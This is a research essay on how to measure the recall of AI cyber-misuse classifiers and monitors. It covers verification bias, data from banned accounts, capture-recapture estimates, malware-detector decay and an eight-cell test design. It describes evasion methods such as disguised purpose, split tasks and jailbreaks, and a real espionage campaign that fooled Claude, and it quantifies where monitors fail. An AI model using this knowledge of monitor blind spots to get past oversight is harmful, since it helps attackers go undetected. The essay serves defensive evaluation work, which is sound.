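OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking's refusals of cyber requests partly on production conversations. It chose some because a classifier had flagged them and others by clustering similar conversations. Using flagged conversations does little harm in a test of the model's refusals, but it would inflate the measured recall of a monitor that resembled the classifier.

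The test for Astra's misuse monitor combines borderline or risky cases from production traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in production. OpenAI scored the two tiers together, which avoids multiplying unrelated figures. It reports that the reasoning monitor did about as well as GPT-5.5's.

This design is better than sampling only flagged traffic. Investigators may find misuse through leads unrelated to the monitor, and the synthetic examples can cover attacks that no detector has found. But OpenAI chose the mixture to cover important cases rather than to match how often each occurs, so even with perfect labels the test wouldn't measure the share of real misuse that the monitor catches.

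OpenAI's threat model for Astra assesses risk at the level of operations and campaigns, and includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. A test made of separate conversations, as this one appears to be, also can't measure recall on a campaign. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the monitors now read more context for users OpenAI considers high-risk. That should help against split tasks, but only after something about the user has looked suspicious.

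OpenAI also used a capability benchmark in a less circular way. It tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on ExploitBench with Astra's safeguards on, and none produced a qualifying exploit. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that elicited help with exploit development, and then added defences against them. As with Anthropic's patch for the Amazon technique, success against known attacks did not reliably predict success against new ones.

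GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that followed later in September, use the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. OpenAI's newer safeguards include classifiers that read activations, which OpenAI trains separately for each model. Applying a recall figure from GPT-5.6 to Sol or Luna would therefore be riskier than applying the ChatGPT agent's figures to GPT-5 was.

### Sessions that a probe picked out

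Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, which also contains the category test with no misses, includes two tests based on real traffic. For one, Anthropic sampled vulnerability-finding sessions that its monitoring probes had flagged and used a language model to grade them. Some sessions involved searching compiled programs for flaws, which Fable 5.1 should block, and others involved searching source code, which it should allow. The misses by Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards on compiled programs came from this test, and Anthropic mentions no such misses by Fable 5.1's safeguards.

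The test can include only sessions that the probes surfaced, which can inflate measured recall. In an invented case with 1,000 harmful sessions, the probes surface 700, and the classifier flags 690 of those. Measured recall is 690/700, or 98.6%. If the classifier flags none of the other 300, true recall is 690/1,000, or 69%.

More generally, let $s$ be the share of harmful sessions that the probes surface, $r_s$ the classifier's recall on those sessions, and $r_u$ its recall on the rest. True recall is

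$$R = s\,r_s + (1-s)\,r_u,$$

and the test measures only $r_s$, so it overstates recall by

$$r_s - R = (1-s)(r_s-r_u).$$

The overstatement is small if the probes catch nearly all misuse sessions, so that $s$ is close to 1, or if the classifier does about as well on the sessions they miss as on those they catch. The table gives true recall when measured recall is 98.6%.

| Harmful sessions surfaced | True recall if the classifier misses all the rest | True recall if it flags half of the rest |
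|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69.0% | 84.0% |
| 95% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| 99.5% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Anthropic doesn't publish $s$. It may be high, because a developer can accept many more false alarms from a probe that only collects sessions for study than from one that blocks users. OpenAI, for example, deliberately made its topic classifiers flag broadly, although their recall of 90% or more is for detecting a topic, not harm.

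The case in the middle column of the table could also occur in practice. If the monitoring probes are the same as the probe that screens Fable 5.1's traffic, or miss the same sessions, the second-stage classifier never receives the sessions missing from the test, so $r_u$ is zero or close to it. Anthropic does not explain how the two sets of probes are related.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. If doctors do a biopsy only when a scan looks abnormal, they never find the tumours that the scan missed, and the scan seems more sensitive than it is.

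For harmless sessions, the bias runs in the opposite direction and overstates the false-positive rate. Suppose the probes surface 10,000 of a million harmless sessions and the classifier blocks 500, all among those 10,000. The test would show a false-positive rate of 5%, although the classifier blocked only 0.05% of all harmless sessions. Comparing two models on the same sessions can still be useful. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked less of the source-code work than Fable 5 did, and there is no obvious reason the sampling would have produced that result.

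Anthropic's other traffic test is less circular, because harmless cyber work is common and a developer can find plenty of it without relying so heavily on a misuse detector. Anthropic took a general mixture of cyber-related sessions from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

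Even here, the grader judged one session at a time, so if a user had split an exploit project across several sessions, the grader would probably have put the parts in the harmless set.

### What 832 banned accounts did

Developers can also draw realistic tests from attackers they have already caught. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This gave 13,873 observations, and the median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

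All four capability evaluations in the cyber chapter of the Fable 5.1 card concern finding or exploiting software flaws. The largest, ExploitGym, has 869 known vulnerabilities and gives the model an input that triggers each one. The people behind the banned accounts mostly wanted to do other things. The table shows some of the techniques they used and the nearest tests that developers run. Irregular is a security company that tests models for OpenAI.

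| Technique | Share of accounts | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% | Anthropic's ransomware tasks |
| Obfuscating files or information | 64.7% | Irregular's evasion challenges |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% | Anthropic's data-theft tasks |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% | Irregular's evasion challenges |
| Moving to other machines in a network | 6.5% | Irregular's network-attack simulations |

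Anthropic's tasks in this table come from its automated robustness test, not a capability benchmark. A developer that wanted benchmark transcripts closer to real misuse could run its classifier on transcripts from a suite like Irregular's as well as from ExploitBench. The score would still measure coverage of openly stated tasks, but those tasks would include more of what attackers ask for.

The rarest technique in the table, using Claude to move through networks, may be the most important to catch. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the 54 accounts that used this technique averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. A classifier could miss all 54 and still catch 93.5% of the accounts.

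Weighting recall by this risk score would emphasise such accounts, but it would be partly circular because the score draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, alongside threat intelligence and other evidence. If the classifiers missed an attacker's worst behaviour, that attacker might get a low score and count for little in the test.

Some techniques common in real attacks, such as manipulating cloud infrastructure or escaping from software containers, rarely appear in the study. Attackers may not need an AI model's help with them. Anthropic may also be worse at detecting them, or may tend to ban accounts before they reach that stage. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

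The same uncertainty affects trends. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think the share rose because attackers were doing more inside compromised networks, but accept that better detection may have contributed.

### The November 2025 campaign

The account with the highest possible risk score, 100, belonged to the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The operators had broken into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. They presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing and divided it into tasks that each looked routine. A capability benchmark run includes neither form of evasion.

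The campaign relied far more on existing tools than on the kind of custom exploit that ExploitBench requires. The operators ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a version of Linux made for security testing and connected it to open-source hacking tools. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft.

A list of techniques would not have singled out the campaign either, because it used 30 and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute its danger to how the operators had Claude chain the steps together and decide what to do next. A test that scores individual requests would miss this, even if the requests came from the campaign's own transcripts.

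Anthropic did catch the campaign, which is evidence that disguise and splitting don't always work against a provider that also investigates accounts. However, it caught the operators only after some intrusions had succeeded, and one detected campaign doesn't show how many similar ones escaped notice.

### Why caught attackers cannot give recall

A provider's recall depends on how many attackers it missed, so it can't be calculated from a study of banned accounts, which includes only attackers the provider caught. Catching 832 accounts would mean a recall of 83% if 1,000 had been misusing Claude, but only 4% if 20,000 had. The count of 832 also leaves out some banned accounts, because Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to map.

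The study can't supply the weights for an average over kinds of attack, either. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of all attackers and the provider detects a share $d_k$ of them, its share among the detected attackers is

$$\frac{w_k d_k}{\sum_j w_j d_j}.$$

If a provider catches 80% of 500 attackers who ask openly and 10% of 500 who split their work, the open attackers make up half of the total but 89% of those caught. Weighting each group's recall by its share of the caught attackers gives an overall recall of 72%, but the true recall is 45%.

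Developers can still use caught accounts to find gaps by replaying them through a new classifier, where a miss would reveal a real weakness. But Anthropic has already updated its classifiers and expanded its probes in response to this study, so testing them on the 832 accounts would now be circular in the strict sense.

### What two detectors could estimate

A second detector can sometimes show how much the first one misses. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate the number of animals in a population they can't see all at once. They mark the animals in one catch, then count how many in a second catch are already marked.

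Suppose detector A finds $n_A$ harmful accounts, detector B finds $n_B$, and $m$ accounts appear on both lists. If the detectors are independent, B's catches are a fair sample for testing A, and the estimates are

$$\hat R_A = \frac{m}{n_B}, \qquad \hat N = \frac{n_A n_B}{m},$$

where $\hat R_A$ is A's recall and $\hat N$ is the total number of harmful accounts. If A finds 600, B finds 500 and 300 are on both lists, A's recall is about 60% and the total is about 1,000. Together the detectors found 800, so about 200 escaped both.

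Independence here means that detector A is equally likely to catch a harmful account whether or not detector B catches it. The method also requires both detectors to cover the same accounts over the same period and both lists to be free of false alarms.

Independence is hard to achieve because some attackers are easier for every detector to catch. In another invented population, 500 attackers are careless and each detector catches 90% of them, while 500 are careful and each detector catches 10%. Within each group, the detectors are independent. Each detector catches 500 attackers in total, and 410 of these are caught by both, so each detector's estimated recall is 82% when its true recall is 50%. The estimated number of attackers missed by both detectors is about 20, while the true number is 410.

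Separating the two groups would fix this example, but a provider rarely knows in advance which attackers are careful. The careful group would also have only five accounts on both lists, so its estimate would be very imprecise.

The two stages of Fable 5.1's safeguards can't serve as the two detectors, because the first stage also flags every account that the second stage flags. The formula would give the first stage a recall of 100% no matter how many attackers it missed.

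OpenAI is better placed to estimate how much cyber content its classifiers miss, because Astra's first tier runs activation-based and older topic classifiers side by side, and either can escalate a conversation. The overlap between what the two flag could be used to estimate how much both miss, although both would tend to miss the same well-disguised requests. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated. This should help, but a request can be hard for both even when they share no training data.

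Evidence from outside the conversation is more likely to be independent. A victim's server logs, for example, don't depend on how the attacker worded the prompts. But they have a different bias, because an attack that the classifier blocked may never produce a victim. A list of known victims would contain too many attacks that the classifier missed, which would make the classifier's recall look too low. The provider could reduce this bias by also collecting failed attacks from outside sources, such as seized criminal chat logs.

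Anthropic's study drew on both automated safeguards and human investigators, so the company could publish how many accounts each route found and how many both found, which would allow an estimate of recall. If the investigators often start from automated flags, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too high. It would then be an upper limit, which is still useful if it is low. A random audit of unflagged traffic wouldn't need to assume that the two routes are independent, but it would require far more labelling because misuse is rare.

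## Malware detectors tested on later malware

Even a test built from real misuse contains only attacks that somebody had already found, while a deployed classifier must also catch later ones. Researchers building detectors for Android malware (malicious phone apps) met this problem years before AI developers had misuse classifiers to test. Their detectors had near-perfect published scores but scored much lower when tested only on apps newer than the training data.

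### From mixed dates to later apps

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested published malware detectors, including Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and excluded the rest. Drebin classifies apps by features such as the permissions they request, and MaMaDroid by which of their functions call which others.

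The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ with recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Researchers had usually shuffled all their apps, trained on nine tenths and tested on the rest. A detector could therefore learn from apps released in 2016 and then be tested on apps from 2014. Malware also comes in families of close variants, so most test samples had relatives in the training set. Pendlebury and colleagues compared this method with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 259,230 apps and tested on apps from the four years after the training period. It also replaced MaMaDroid with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

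| Detector | Later apps from | F1, dates mixed | F1, later apps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2015–16 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2015–16 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 2015–18 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015–18 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

Low recall explains most of the poor scores on later apps. In the two-year test, Drebin's recall averaged 0.48 and MaMaDroid's 0.20, while both had a precision of at least 0.75. A provider that tracks only complaints about false alarms might not notice this kind of decay.

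Part of MaMaDroid's drop in performance came from how Pendlebury and colleagues trained it. When they raised the share of malware in the training apps from a tenth to half, its score on later apps rose from 0.32 to 0.53, but its false positives also rose, from 274 to 4,160. In *TESSERACT's evaluation framework and its use of MaMaDroid* (Bentham's Gaze, 2019), one of MaMaDroid's creators welcomed Pendlebury and colleagues' framework but thought an early version of their paper had misinterpreted parts of the MaMaDroid work.

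### Three rules and a score over time

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- **Train only on the past.** Every training app must be older than every test app.
- **Match the periods.** Malware and harmless apps must come from the same months. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by which Android functions existed at the time.
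- **Keep a realistic ratio.** The share of malware in the test should match its share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android.

Breaking the rule about ratios can hide decay completely. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, Drebin had an F1 of 0.94 on later apps and MaMaDroid had 0.96. A detector that flagged every app in that test would have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. With 10% malware, its F1 would be 0.18.

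They also introduced a measure called area under time, or AUT, which averages a detector's performance over the test period:

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{n-1}+\tfrac{1}{2}s_n}{n-1}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the detector's score in month $k$, and $n$ is the number of months. The first and last months count half as much as the others. Suppose a detector's recall over four months is 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. Its AUT is (0.45 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.70. A detector with a steady recall of 0.70 has the same AUT but would be the better choice for the fifth month.

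The average hid similar differences in the real data. Drebin's AUT over four years was 0.50, but its score fell from 0.75 in the first three months to 0.14 in the last three. The neural network had looked more durable than Drebin in the original two-year test, but Kan and colleagues found almost no difference between the two over four years.

### Decay in newer studies

These studies cover old apps and detectors, but newer research also finds that detectors get worse on later malware. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained four standard detectors on the first two years. The best detector missed 1.7% of malware from around the training period, 50.5% from 2016–17 and 64.1% from 2018 onwards. Its false-positive rate fell slightly.

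The 1.7% makes the detector look somewhat better than it is. Haque and colleagues tested it on apps from December 2013 and December 2014 but trained it on apps from the other months of both years, so the training data included apps released after December 2013. Their dataset also has a far higher proportion of malware than is found in real use. That would inflate F1, but it doesn't affect the share of malware missed, which is calculated from malware alone.

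Following the three rules doesn't guarantee stable results. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, found very different performance on two Android datasets covering the same period. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, ran six detectors on 18 splits, each with two years of training data followed by two years of test data. On apps from one large collection, F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the years. Every detector beat the others on some measure in at least one split.

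Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately naive detector that looks only at an app's package name, the identifier its developer gives it. It did about as well as the serious detectors and sometimes better. Package names reveal almost nothing about what an app does, so a detector can evidently pass a test on later apps by using a shortcut that still works on them. A misuse classifier that recognises a benchmark's harness could likewise pass a test on next year's tasks if they run in the same harness.

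Splitting data by date may not put any new kinds of attack in the test set either. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) shows this for network intrusion detectors. The paper's time split put the earliest 70% of each attack family in the training set and the rest in the test set, so every family appeared in both. Three detectors caught 96% to 100% of these later attacks. When the researchers left a whole family out of training, average detection of that family was only 18% to 70%.

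### What retraining recovers

A developer can slow the decay by labelling some new samples and retraining. Pendlebury and colleagues tried this every month, choosing the apps whose classifications were least certain. The table shows the two-year AUT for F1.

| Apps labelled over two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
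| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling one app in a hundred gave Drebin more than half the benefit of labelling them all. But even with every label, neither detector matched its score on mixed dates, because each month's malware still arrived before the detector could train on it.

*DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store and that an average company can review about 80 by hand. Labelling 1% of those submissions could therefore mean 100 apps a day. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, reduced the work by having experts label the most informative samples and using the detector's own labels where its confidence was high. This cut manual labelling by up to 90% on Android and Windows malware, with results comparable to full retraining.

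Both methods are weak against attacks that the detector confidently classifies as harmless. The detector won't send such an attack to an expert, and if it labels the attack itself, it will train on its own mistake.

### Time splits for language-model safeguards

The closest published equivalent for language models is the test of a jailbreak detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The researchers trained the detector, a small language model, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

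That is much less decay than in the malware studies, but many of the later jailbreaks were not new. Piet and colleagues simulated most of them by sampling from 76 templates on a jailbreak-sharing website, with popular templates more likely to appear, so a template from the first month could keep reappearing. If, hypothetically, 80% of the prompts at the end used old templates and the detector caught all of those, it would have missed 27.5% of the prompts with new templates.

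Retraining the detector weekly on its own labels reduced misses from about 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and worked as well as retraining on human labels. Piet and colleagues caution that this method depends on jailbreaks changing slowly and would fail on a completely new technique. They also assumed that attackers were not adapting to the detector.

Only the templates have meaningful dates in this test. Piet and colleagues filled them with harmful requests drawn at random from existing collections, so a prompt from December could contain the same sort of request as one from February. The test therefore measures how performance decays on new templates and provides no evidence about new kinds of harmful request.

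Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, studied a commercial guard model made by Sangfor, where some of them work. They tested the version deployed on 30 March 2026 on six threats that appeared in its traffic over the next three months. Three were ways of disguising a request, such as rewriting it in classical Chinese, and three were kinds of content, such as help with gambling. The model's F1 ranged from 22% to 84% on these threats and from 77% to 94% on six public benchmarks.

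This comparison exaggerates the decay because the researchers chose threats that had slipped past the guard. Some of the threats also weren't new. Role-play jailbreaks were common in 2023, so the date on that threat is when Sangfor decided to deal with it. F1 also doesn't show which kind of error the guard made. The guard scored 84% on role-play prompts, its highest F1 on the six threats, but it did so by flagging 67% of the harmless ones. On gambling, it caught only 43% of the harmful requests.

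Retraining the guard for a new threat took 16 to 24 hours and brought F1 on that threat to at least 96%. That score, like the 99% that Anthropic reported for its patch against Amazon's technique, is for a known problem. The 16 to 24 hours also don't include the time it takes somebody to notice the threat.

### How far the malware comparison goes

Capability benchmarks have the same weakness as collections of old malware. They use published flaws because these are easy to gather, while attackers move on to others. However, there are good reasons to expect a misuse classifier's performance to decay less on new targets than a malware detector's does on later malware.

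Drebin relies on details such as permissions and function calls, which change as Android changes. A language-model classifier can respond to the meaning of a request. A request for a working exploit is much the same whether the flaw dates from 2024 or 2026, and a model trained on text about thousands of memory errors may recognise work on a new one. The OSS-Fuzz result for Claude Fable 5 supports this, since its classifiers stopped openly stated attacks even when the prompt identified no flaw.

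The comparison with malware detectors is closer for new ways of evading the classifier. Piet's and Ming's teams found gaps when requests came in unfamiliar forms, as did Amazon's researchers with Fable 5. Tests that withheld whole datasets from training also showed gaps. A classifier that can judge a request's purpose may still rely on wording or topic, so this ability isn't evidence that it will judge purpose when under attack.

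Malware developers also get feedback differently from people who attack hosted models. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. Someone attacking a hosted model has to experiment on the provider's system, where each failure may draw attention to their account. They can practise privately on open guard models, but those may not miss the same attacks as the provider's system.

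The timescales differ too. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a four-year decay curve would be of little use to it. In the extended malware study, Drebin's score fell only from 0.85 to about 0.75 in the first three months. A developer that updates its classifier often mainly needs to know how many attacks get through between updates.

### What a time-split test of a misuse classifier needs

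The test has to separate the date of the target from the date of the technique. To measure the effect of new targets, a tester would use flaws disclosed after the cutoff and keep the way of asking unchanged. To measure the effect of new techniques, the tester would keep the same targets and use evasion methods first seen after the cutoff. Changing both at once would show how well the classifier does on recent attacks but not why it fails.

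The rule "train only on the past" is also harder to follow with language models. The cutoff has to apply to the classifier's training examples, its threshold, the written policy behind it, and the data used to pretrain the underlying language model, which might otherwise include articles about the test flaws. Labels can come later, provided they don't influence the classifier.

The harmless sessions should come from the same months and use the same model version and tools as the harmful ones. If the harmful transcripts came from a newer model, a classifier might separate the two groups by writing style. An activation probe could also do worse because the underlying model had changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this problem.

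Testing at a realistic ratio of harmful to harmless sessions is impractical because misuse is so rare. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, a test with 500 harmful sessions would need about five million harmless ones. It is easier to measure recall and the false-positive rate separately and then calculate precision for the expected ratio. F1 is a poor choice because it depends heavily on that ratio. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.95 when half of the sessions are harmful, but only 0.15 when one in 10,000 is. AUT would be more useful if it averaged recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

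The test also needs enough new cases. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 apps in each time slot, while ExploitBench has 41 flaws in total. A tester would probably have to pool cases from several months and many programs, and should report results separately for kinds of attack absent from the training data.

No published study appears to have tested a cyber misuse classifier on later misuse. A developer could start with material it already has, by saving each released classifier (and, for an activation probe, the model whose activations it reads) and running the classifier on misuse discovered after its release.

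## Test designs that hold out purpose, structure and target

Splitting a test by date shows how a classifier handles later attacks. Attackers' requests also differ from benchmark tasks in whether they state their purpose and whether they ask for the whole job at once. The table compares earlier tests on these points. Its last column shows whether each score would probably be too high or too low if read as the share of all misuse that the classifier catches.

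| Test | Purpose | Task | Target | Who built it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, ExploitBench | Stated | Whole | Known | Lee and Brumley | Too high |
| Fable 5, OSS-Fuzz | Stated | Whole | New | Anthropic | Too high |
| Fable 5, automated attacker | Disguised | Whole or split | Written for the test | Anthropic | Either way |
| Fable 5.1, category test | Not published | Not published | Not published | Anthropic | Too high |
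| Fable 5.1, split sessions | Disguised | Split | Known | Trajectory Labs | Gives no rate |
| Guards on DecompBench | Disguised | Split | Simulated | Kothamasu and colleagues | Too low |
| Stateful defences | Disguised | Split | Exam questions | Brown and colleagues | Either way |
| Oxford transcripts | Disguised at first | Split | Simulated | Pramod and colleagues | Too high |
| Gemini narratives | Disguised | Whole | Not specified | Google | Too high |
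| OpenAI's hard cases | Mixed | Mixed | Real | OpenAI | Too low for ordinary misuse |
| Sessions that Anthropic's probes flagged | Mixed | Single sessions | Real | Anthropic | Too high |
| Later Android malware | None given | Whole | New | Pendlebury and colleagues | Small for those years |

Developers' tests of their own classifiers are mostly biased towards high scores. DecompBench is biased towards low scores because it was designed to produce parts that would get past a safeguard.

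No controlled test in the table uses an attack that is disguised, split into parts and aimed at a new target. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had all three features.

### Eight cells

A developer should first say which attackers the safeguards have to stop, and from doing what. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes this the first of five steps. Without this step, nobody can tell whether the test cases are the right ones.

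Comparing an artificial test with a realistic one is not enough to explain a classifier's misses. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect cyber misuse of Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. At one setting, the probe caught 92.1% of the harmful sessions in a synthetic set but only 72.7% of those from deployment, even though more than half of its training conversations came from deployment. The two kinds of session differ in so many ways that this comparison cannot show which differences caused the 19-point gap.

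To find causes, a tester can start from benchmark tasks and change one factor at a time. The purpose can be stated or disguised, the task whole or split, and the target known or new, which gives eight combinations. A capability benchmark usually covers one of them.

A task might openly ask for an exploit for a published flaw in a PDF reader. In the disguised version, the user claims to be checking whether a patch works. In the split version, the user asks for one piece at a time. The new-target version uses a similar flaw disclosed after the cutoff for everything that shaped the classifier, as in a time split. Changing the target is the least controlled of the three changes because no two flaws are equally hard to exploit.

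A user can split a task and still state its purpose by announcing the aim before sending the parts. Testing this case separates the effect of splitting the task from the effect of hiding the aim. The red-teamers who attacked Fable 5.1 mostly did both at once.

Software can produce many of these versions. Alfano and colleagues' automated red-teamer keeps the attacker's objective and the computer environment separate from the harness, the model, the user's persona and the length of the session, so a tester can vary one and hold the others constant.

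The tester should run every harmful version with the model's safeguards off. If the model can no longer complete the attack, the disguise has ruined the task, and the classifier does no harm by missing it. Brown and colleagues' filters for whether a question can be answered and whether it is hard enough are also worth adopting. Their third filter keeps only questions that a Claude model refuses, so it would fill a classifier test with cases that some safeguard already recognises.

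### Harmless twins and one threshold

Each harmful case needs a harmless counterpart, a session with the same software, tools and harness and about the same length, in which the user wants something the policy permits. For the PDF reader, the user might want to repair the flaw and write a test for the repair. Pramod and colleagues also include harmless counterparts to their split attacks.

In the split cells, some twins should contain honest requests identical to the attacker's. The tester should report how many twins do, because retraining can't fix the classifier's misses on them.

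The threshold should be the same in all eight cells, because nobody knows in deployment which cell a user belongs to. The tester would set it on ordinary traffic, for example so that the classifier flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. The tester has to set it again after every retraining. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained one detector of planted instructions five times, changing only the random seed, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

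The twins will usually have a higher false-positive rate than ordinary traffic. Alfano and colleagues chose thresholds that would flag 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. At those thresholds, their probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the main test, but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. A developer who reports a false-positive rate therefore has to say which harmless sessions it was measured on.

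### An example with invented numbers

At the threshold in this example, the classifier flags 0.1% of ordinary harmless traffic. Recall is the share of harmful projects in which it flags something before the attacker finishes.

| Purpose | Task | Target | Recall | Harmless twins flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Whole | Known | 99% | 30% |
| Stated | Whole | New | 97% | 28% |
| Stated | Split | Known | 94% | 12% |
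| Stated | Split | New | 91% | 11% |
| Disguised | Whole | Known | 85% | 26% |
| Disguised | Whole | New | 80% | 24% |
| Disguised | Split | Known | 45% | 10% |
| Disguised | Split | New | 28% | 9% |

The average is about 77% and the worst cell is 28%. Someone who ran only the benchmark would report 99%.

Compared with the top row, a new target lowers recall by 2 points, splitting the task by 5 and disguising the purpose by 14. If these losses added up, recall in the bottom row would be 78%. It is 50 points lower because splitting reduces recall far more when the purpose is disguised. With a known target, splitting lowers recall by 40 points when the purpose is disguised and by 5 when it is not. A disguised request still contains the whole task, and the purpose of a split request can still be visible, but a request with both changes leaves the classifier little to detect. Testing each change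 only on its own would miss this interaction, which is why the design fills all eight cells.

Recall in the worst cell is a better guide to real use than average recall, because attackers can move to that cell. The average doesn't estimate recall in real use, since it weights the cells as if attackers were spread evenly over them.

The lowest of eight recall measurements is low partly by chance. If true recall were 80% in all eight cells and each cell had 50 independent tasks, the lowest measured recall would average about 72%. The tester should therefore run new cases in the worst cell before reporting its recall.

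The classifier also flags 30% of the twins in the top row, so part of its 99% recall comes from reacting to the subject matter.

A large developer could afford such a test. ExploitBench runs with Mythos Preview cost roughly $200 an episode. At that price, running 50 tasks in each of eight cells, along with their twins, would cost about $160,000.

### Keeping whole groups out of training

As with the Oxford transcripts, everything derived from one task should go entirely into either the training data or the test data. Shire and Kim do this with every paraphrase and obfuscated version of a prompt. Alfano and colleagues also keep related conversations together, and they calculate their error bars from 3,619 groups instead of 6,282 separate sessions. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, asks developers to avoid overlap between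 training data and capability tests and to measure any that remains, which is also good advice for testing classifiers.

Tests of a misuse classifier should hold out targets, techniques, authors and harnesses. Holding out one of each at the same time wastes data. If 10,000 transcripts are spread evenly over ten targets, five techniques, five authors and four harnesses, only ten transcripts will belong to all four held-out groups. Only 4,320 will belong to none of them and be available for training.

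It is more practical to hold out purpose, structure and target one at a time, retrain the classifier each time, and compare how much its performance drops. The developer can then write a small test set that is new in all three respects. If a second-stage classifier is too expensive to retrain, the developer should choose the held-out groups before training starts.

Averaging over withheld groups can hide how large the gap is for some of them. Some of the datasets that Fomin withheld contained only everyday harmless text, which was easy to classify whether or not the classifier had trained on that dataset. On five datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, the gap was 12.5 points, compared with 8.4 overall.

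Alfano and colleagues labeled their training and test data with the same language-model procedure and policy, so they can't count attacks that the procedure overlooks. Labels from a separate team would reduce this problem.

### A sealed set built by outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside testers can use different methods to show whether a safety conclusion holds up. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that a developer's own tests may have blind spots, and that outside assessors may write harmful questions privately.

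Shire and Kim's results suggest that outsiders should write the harmless cases as well. They tested detectors on harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble attacks, some written for the benchmark and others drawn from public collections. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its ordinary test data still flagged about a third of the public prompts. Extra training on harmless prompts similar to those written for the benchmark nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts of that kind, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. Shire and Kim did not try training on examples matched to the public prompts, which might have helped. Still, a developer that writes its own twins could easily produce a classifier that handles only those twins well.

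In a sealed test, the outsiders would write both sides, keep the files and publish a checksum, a short code that would change if anyone later altered them. They would run the cases against the deployed system and give the developer only the counts for each cell.

The Forum describes private questions about capabilities that harmless users are unlikely to need. Such questions are easy to label, but a set of only these would leave out the dual-use work that is hardest for classifiers. The sealed set should include that work, along with its twins.

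### Counting finished projects

A classifier can flag most attempts and still let some determined attackers finish. Alfano and colleagues replayed 1,282 successful attacks on Beam, recorded by an automated attacker called Shade, and their probe flagged 93% of them by the end of the harmful turn. The attacks pursued 88 harmful goals and achieved 77 of them at least once. The probe missed at least one success for 16 of those 77 goals, so it stopped 79% of the achieved goals.

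The test should therefore also record whether the harmful project succeeds with the safeguards on, with them off, and with only a weaker model available. Brown and colleagues also compare against a weak model, subtracting its success rate in their measure of misuse uplift.

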